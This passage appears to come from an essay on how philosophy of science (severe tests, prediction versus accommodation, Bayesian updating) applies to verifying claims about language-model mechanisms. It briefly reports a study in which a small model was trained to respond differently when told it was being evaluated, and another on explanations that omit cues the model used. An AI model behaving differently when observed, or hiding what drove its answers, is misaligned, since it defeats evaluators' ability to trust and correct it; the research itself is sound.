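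Critics reply that even if individual scientists fail to think of a rival, science as a whole may not. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, finds two answers to this criticism inadequate and adds that Stanford gives no evidence that currently accepted theories are likely to have plausible unconceived rivals. Others put the burden on the doubter. Philip Kitcher, for example, says that someone should produce a rival explanation, and then scientists can judge whether it is serious enough to shake their confidence.

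Kitcher's demand is more reasonable for a mature science than for research on language models. Physicists have spent centuries looking for alternatives to their theories, whereas researchers have studied most circuits for a few years at most. Someone testing a closed model should therefore reserve a noticeable share of probability for mechanisms they haven't listed, though nobody can calculate how much.

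Some constructed rivals deserve less weight. André Kukla pointed out that any theory T has a rival on which the world behaves according to T when someone observes it and differently otherwise. Stanford dismisses such rivals because they cast the same doubt on every belief, as Descartes' deceiving demon does. But a language model, unlike a stone, can sometimes detect that it is being observed. Santos-Grueiro trained a small model to respond differently when its instructions announced an evaluation, so for language models such a rival can be an ordinary hypothesis.

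### Risky predictions and severe tests

Philosophers have also tried to define a good test without using prior odds. For Karl Popper, a passed test counts only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory one would have expected a different result. Predicting "different" for two unrelated strings is safe, but predicting it for HGDB is risky for anyone who had expected a letter counter.

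The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the statistician and philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a *severe* test: a hypothesis passes one to the extent that it would probably have failed if it were false. A rearranged pair is a severe test for ruling out letter counting, since a letter counter passes it only 5 percent of the time, but it does not help rule out a model that reads the strings as four-digit numbers.

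Popper, Mayo and Bayesians agree that a result doesn't count in a mechanism's favor if it would have appeared anyway, but they disagree about how to interpret a good result. Popper denied that evidence could make a theory probable, so a theory that survives testing is only "tentatively accepted". Mayo's severity is not a probability that the hypothesis is true either. Suppose a tester proposes a far-fetched mechanism, with odds of 1 to 1,000 that it is right, and it passes a rearranged-pair test. For Mayo, the low starting odds don't change the severity of the pass, while a Bayesian would raise the odds to 19 to 1,000 and still consider the mechanism very unlikely.

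Severity also depends on how the tester arrived at the hypothesis. If someone tries 20 wrong mechanisms, each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Reporting only the mechanism that passed would make the test look severe when it wasn't. Mayo applies this to a study that looked for correlations between many infant experiences and many later traits, where some strong correlations were bound to turn up by chance. A Bayesian can reach a similar verdict by giving each of the 20 candidates a small prior probability, although the likelihood ratio for the surviving mechanism is still 19. The Bayesian also needs to know how many candidates there were, and published accounts of circuits often omit the candidates that failed.

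Unlisted mechanisms are a problem for severity too. To know how likely a hypothesis would be to fail a test if it were false, the tester has to know the ways it could be false. In practice, testers can establish severity only against the errors they have thought of.

### What a good fit leaves out

In 2000 the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler objected in *Psychological Review* to the common practice of supporting a theory by showing that a model with adjustable parameters fits the data well. They argued that a good fit doesn't show which results the theory could not have fitted, how precisely the data rule out those results, or whether anyone had reason to expect them.

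Claims about circuits can fail in each of these ways. The account "the model compares the letters somehow" would fit any answer to HGDB, so the actual answer doesn't support it. A small sample may also rule out very little. Suppose a model answers "different" to three of four rearranged pairs. A model that compares positions with a 5 percent slip rate would make at least one error in four about 19 percent of the time, and a model that guesses would get three or more right 31 percent of the time, so the result is compatible with both. A high score on random pairs is expected even if the model only counts letters.

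Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied in 2002 that theory development should begin, but not end, with a good fit. They have a point, because a theory that cannot fit the data is easy to discard. If an account of a closed model wrongly predicts its outputs on ordinary prompts, it is not worth testing on special ones. But this supports using good fit to screen candidates, whereas Roberts and Pashler objected to using it as the main evidence for the candidate that survives.

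Under Bayes' rule, passing a test raises confidence less in a mechanism that could have been adjusted to fit other outcomes. Suppose a test has ten possible outcomes. One mechanism predicts outcome 7. Another has an adjustable setting with ten equally likely values, each of which produces a different one of the ten outcomes. If outcome 7 occurs, the second mechanism can match it with the right setting, but before the test, the probability that it would produce that outcome was only one in ten. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10 to 1 in favor of the first mechanism.

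### Predictions made in advance and fits found afterwards

Researchers usually find a circuit by choosing a behavior, searching for the parts of the network that produce it, and keeping the parts that reproduce it best. The circuit then fits the behavior partly because they selected it for that fit. Philosophers call such a fit *accommodation* and distinguish it from prediction, in which the theory comes first. They have argued since the nineteenth century about whether prediction counts for more. William Whewell thought a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill thought it strange that scientists should care whether the theory or the evidence came first, and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction imaginary.

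Patrick Maher's thought experiment supports giving more weight to results predicted in advance than to results explained afterward. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person about the last toss, because 99 lucky guesses are far less likely than some reliable method of prediction. Marc Lange altered the example so that the tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. Both people then seem equally trustworthy, since anyone can see the pattern. Lange's version suggests that whether an account came before or after the results matters little when the account is one simple rule, but a great deal when it is a patchwork that could have been made to fit any result.

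In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against *overfitting*, which means fitting the accidents of a particular data set along with its real pattern. One guard is a score proposed by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose an account of the string model has one adjustable slip rate and reaches a log-probability of −40 on 200 replies, while a rival account has separate slip rates for twelve kinds of string and reaches −33. The scores are −41 and −45, so the simpler account should predict new replies better, despite its worse fit.

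In Hitchcock and Sober's view, knowing which account came first doesn't help someone who can calculate these scores, but it does help someone who doesn't know how a theorist built a theory, because a successful prediction is evidence that the theorist did not overfit. An outsider who reads a developer's claim often can't see how many circuits the developer tried or how freely the developer adjusted them, so a correct prediction on a new kind of prompt is stronger evidence for them than a good fit to the prompts in the paper.

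He and colleagues measured how often selecting among candidate circuits produces a false finding. In the common practice they studied, researchers use one batch of prompts to estimate how well each candidate set of attention heads carries an answer, and report a circuit if any estimate exceeds a threshold. When every candidate was actually below the threshold, the best by half a percentage point, researchers following this practice would still report a circuit 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000.

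A claim fitted to existing data isn't always suspect. Mayo's example is a class's average test score, which is certain to fit the students' scores because it is calculated from them, yet could hardly be wrong. Likewise, a developer can count the listed prompts on which a circuit reproduces the model's answer and justifiably report 94 out of 100. Experimenters can calculate the wavelength of a sodium lamp's light from the light and dark bands it produces, but on John Worrall's account, the bands support that wavelength only if there is independent support for the wave theory. Similarly, someone who assumes that a model compares positions can use its replies to rearranged pairs to calculate its slip rate, but those replies don't show that it compares positions.

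### Failed tests

A wrong mechanism can still predict an output correctly. A failed prediction also doesn't prove the mechanism wrong, because every prediction about an output depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the model understood the instructions. When a prediction fails, the same rule of probability shows how much to lower confidence in the mechanism and how much in the assumptions.

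Suppose a tester gives the claimed mechanism a probability of 80 percent and the auxiliary assumptions 60 percent, and treats the two as independent. If both hold, the model must answer "different". If either is false, it answers "different" half the time. If the model then answers "same", the probability of the mechanism falls from 80 to 62 percent and that of the assumptions from 60 to 23 percent. The assumptions lose more because they were less probable at the start. If the tester had first checked the assumptions and raised their probability to 95 percent, an answer of "same" would have lowered the mechanism's probability to 17 percent.

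When a prediction fails, blaming an assumption rather than the theory can be right or wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one edit. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent. Almost any tester who had claimed that the model distinguishes valid from invalid conclusions, and who saw only these answers, would have wrongly withdrawn the claim.

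The model's activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions better than its answers did. Villuri and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, on some logical structures and tested it on others. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, the probe rated the valid one higher about 96 percent of the time. The difference between the model's logits for YES and NO was higher for the valid one 89 percent of the time. But that difference was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model answered YES every time. On average, it was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer switches to NO. Moving the switching point to a value fitted on the other structures raised accuracy to 81 percent.

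Here the false assumption was that the model's answer shows which way its evidence leans. An outsider without logits could still have discovered that this was false. When Villuri and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, the average difference moved almost exactly to the switching point and accuracy rose to 82 percent. The experiment is a good example of how to defend a claim after a failed test, because the explanation led to a new prediction that could have failed. Villuri and colleagues also predicted that accuracy would fall as the offset grew across prompt wordings and answer labels, and in 90 configurations of five models it did, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

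These results still don't show that the model knew the answer. A probe given the conclusion without its premises scored 0.82 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance, so part of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. A probe can also read information that the model never uses. The same method sometimes detected a genuine failure. When asked where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid, the model again answered YES to everything, but this time neither its logits nor the probe did much better than chance (0.54 and 0.58).

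Like a shifted threshold, the answer format can hide information that a model has. An 8-billion-parameter version was right 85 percent of the time when it could write freely, partly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. When restricted to those two words, it was right 94 percent of the time. A 4-billion-parameter version told to answer with the arbitrary letters A and B ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards under one ordering of the options. Outsiders should find such a result suspicious, because a model with no information would score near 50 percent, not near zero.

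### A proposed standard for claims about internals

Developers can run tests inside a network that outsiders can't, but favorable results from those tests also need a comparison. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes that researchers pair each favorable result with a control that goes through the same procedure but lacks the variable in question, and count only the excess over that control as evidence. It also proposes that they fix the decision rules before looking at the test data and analyze those data only once.

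Eftekharizadeh tested whether a model draws on what caused its answer when it explains that answer. The study added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert endorsed a wrong option. This raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, the explanation credited the expert in 1.8 percent of cases or fewer. An explanation might leave out the cue because the model never used it or because the model used it without mentioning it, and the outputs are consistent with both possibilities.

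Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for a direction in the activations that encoded the cue, and altered it while the model explained itself. In the most promising case, the direction predicted the cue very well, and altering it had a much larger effect than altering a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of this effect, so most of the effect would have appeared even if the original direction had carried no information about which option the expert named. The experiment's likelihood ratio was much closer to 1 than the first comparison suggested.

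No result from the three main models passed its control. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control alterations differed in size, a problem Eftekharizadeh reports. The standard treats a claim that fails its control as "not established" rather than false, because the model might use the cue through some part that the experiment did not touch. This is the right way to read a single failure, but it also means that no number of failures can refute the claim. Someone who defends a mechanism after many failed tests should say what result would change their mind.

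### How many trials a claim needs

He and colleagues turn the strength of a test into a minimum number of trials. They consider rules that either declare a claim true or keep collecting data. A rule has error level α if, whenever the claim is false, the chance that it ever declares the claim true is at most α. The number of trials it needs depends on the *information distance* D\* between the actual mechanism and the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. Any rule that is sure to establish a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

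log(1/α) / D\*

trials, where log is the natural logarithm.

For a single yes-or-no question, the distance is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the claim is true. With a 5 percent slip rate, a rearranged pair contributes log 19 in 95 percent of cases and −log 19 in the other 5 percent, which averages 0.9 × log 19 = 2.65. At α = 0.05, log(1/α) is 3.00, so the tester needs at least 3.00/2.65, or about 1.1 rearranged pairs on average. Only 23 in 9,999 random pairs are rearrangements, so a random pair contributes 0.0061 on average, and the tester needs at least about 490 random pairs on average.

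These are lower limits. One rearranged pair gives a likelihood ratio of 19, so a simple rule that waits for a ratio of at least 20 would need more pairs. On average, it needs about 2.2 rearranged pairs or about 970 random ones. Choosing the prompts reduces the number of pairs needed by the same factor of more than 400 in both cases.

The calculation assumes that letter counting is the only rival. When there are several, the tester divides the trials among different prompts to make the distance to the nearest rival as large as possible, and D\* is that largest distance. Adding the rival that checks only the end letters does not raise the minimum number of trials, because exchanging the two middle letters separates position comparison from both rivals. Adding every model that compares positions correctly on all pairs except one raises the minimum to about 113 million, because the tester then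 has to spread the trials evenly over all 100 million possible pairs of strings.

If some mechanism that makes the claim false would produce exactly the same data as the real one, D\* is zero. A rule with error level α will then declare the claim true with probability at most α, however many trials are run, which is no better than declaring it true at random with probability α. One such claim is that the string model works from the first letter to the last, because a model that compared the letters backward would produce the same data.

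The distance is also zero between He and colleagues' recurrent network and feed-forward chain if the researcher sees only outputs at the delay where the two match. If the researcher can also record one interior unit with a sensor that misreports 10 percent of the time, the expected evidence reaches 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. The two networks' outputs would also differ one step earlier or later.

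The same limit means that a tester needs many more pairs when the true rate is close to the claimed threshold. Suppose a developer claims that a model answers more than 90 percent of rearranged pairs correctly. At α = 0.05, the tester needs at least about 180 pairs if the true rate is 95 percent, and at least about 5,200 if it is 91 percent. This minimum grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the true rate and the threshold.

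How much testing a claim needs also depends on its form. He and colleagues needed 100 interventions to certify that three attention heads carry the answer when the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 recalls capitals, because they had to find only one set of three that worked. Certifying that no two heads were enough took 331,456, because they had to rule out every pair. Likewise, developers can support the claim that a model uses a certain pathway by finding that pathway, but they must rule out the alternatives to show that it uses no other, which is usually the claim that matters for safety.

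Researchers can also estimate how many interventions a test will need before running it. In seven instruction-tuned models, He and colleagues used small pilot experiments to predict this number for each of 223 claims about circuits, registered the claims and predictions, and then ran the tests on new prompts. They certified 220 of the claims, and for 89 percent of these the number of interventions fell within the registered range. That range was meant to contain 80 percent, so the predictions were slightly too cautious. Outsiders could do something similar with prompts by publishing a prediction, the rival explanation it is supposed to exclude, and the number of replies they expect to need. Readers could then see whether the test could exclude anything.

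### Equivalence that new instruments can end

Whether the distance between two systems is zero depends on the kind of experiment. In 1991 Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made a similar point against philosophers who thought that every theory had a rival with the same observable consequences. What scientists can observe changes as they build new instruments, and so do the auxiliary assumptions they use to derive predictions. Two theories that no one can currently separate may therefore make different predictions later, just as a sensor on one unit can separate He and colleagues' two systems.

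The standard answer to Laudan and Leplin is that a theory may have some equivalent rival at every moment, even if the rival changes. For example, a tester who gains access to log-probabilities can separate the Clock and Pizza networks but still can't tell forward from backward comparison. Access to closed models can also shrink. OpenAI's newer reasoning models don't return log-probabilities, as older models did, so outsiders may no longer be able to tell apart two mechanisms that they once could have.

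Laudan and Leplin also argue that two theories with the same observable consequences can differ in how well other evidence supports them, for instance because only one follows from a more general theory that has passed tests of its own. Suppose researchers examined hundreds of open models and found that nearly all of them compared strings from the first letter to the last. The likelihood ratio between forward and backward comparison in a closed model would still be 1 for every prompt, but the prior odds would favor forward comparison. How strongly they favored it would depend on how much the closed model has in common with the open ones.
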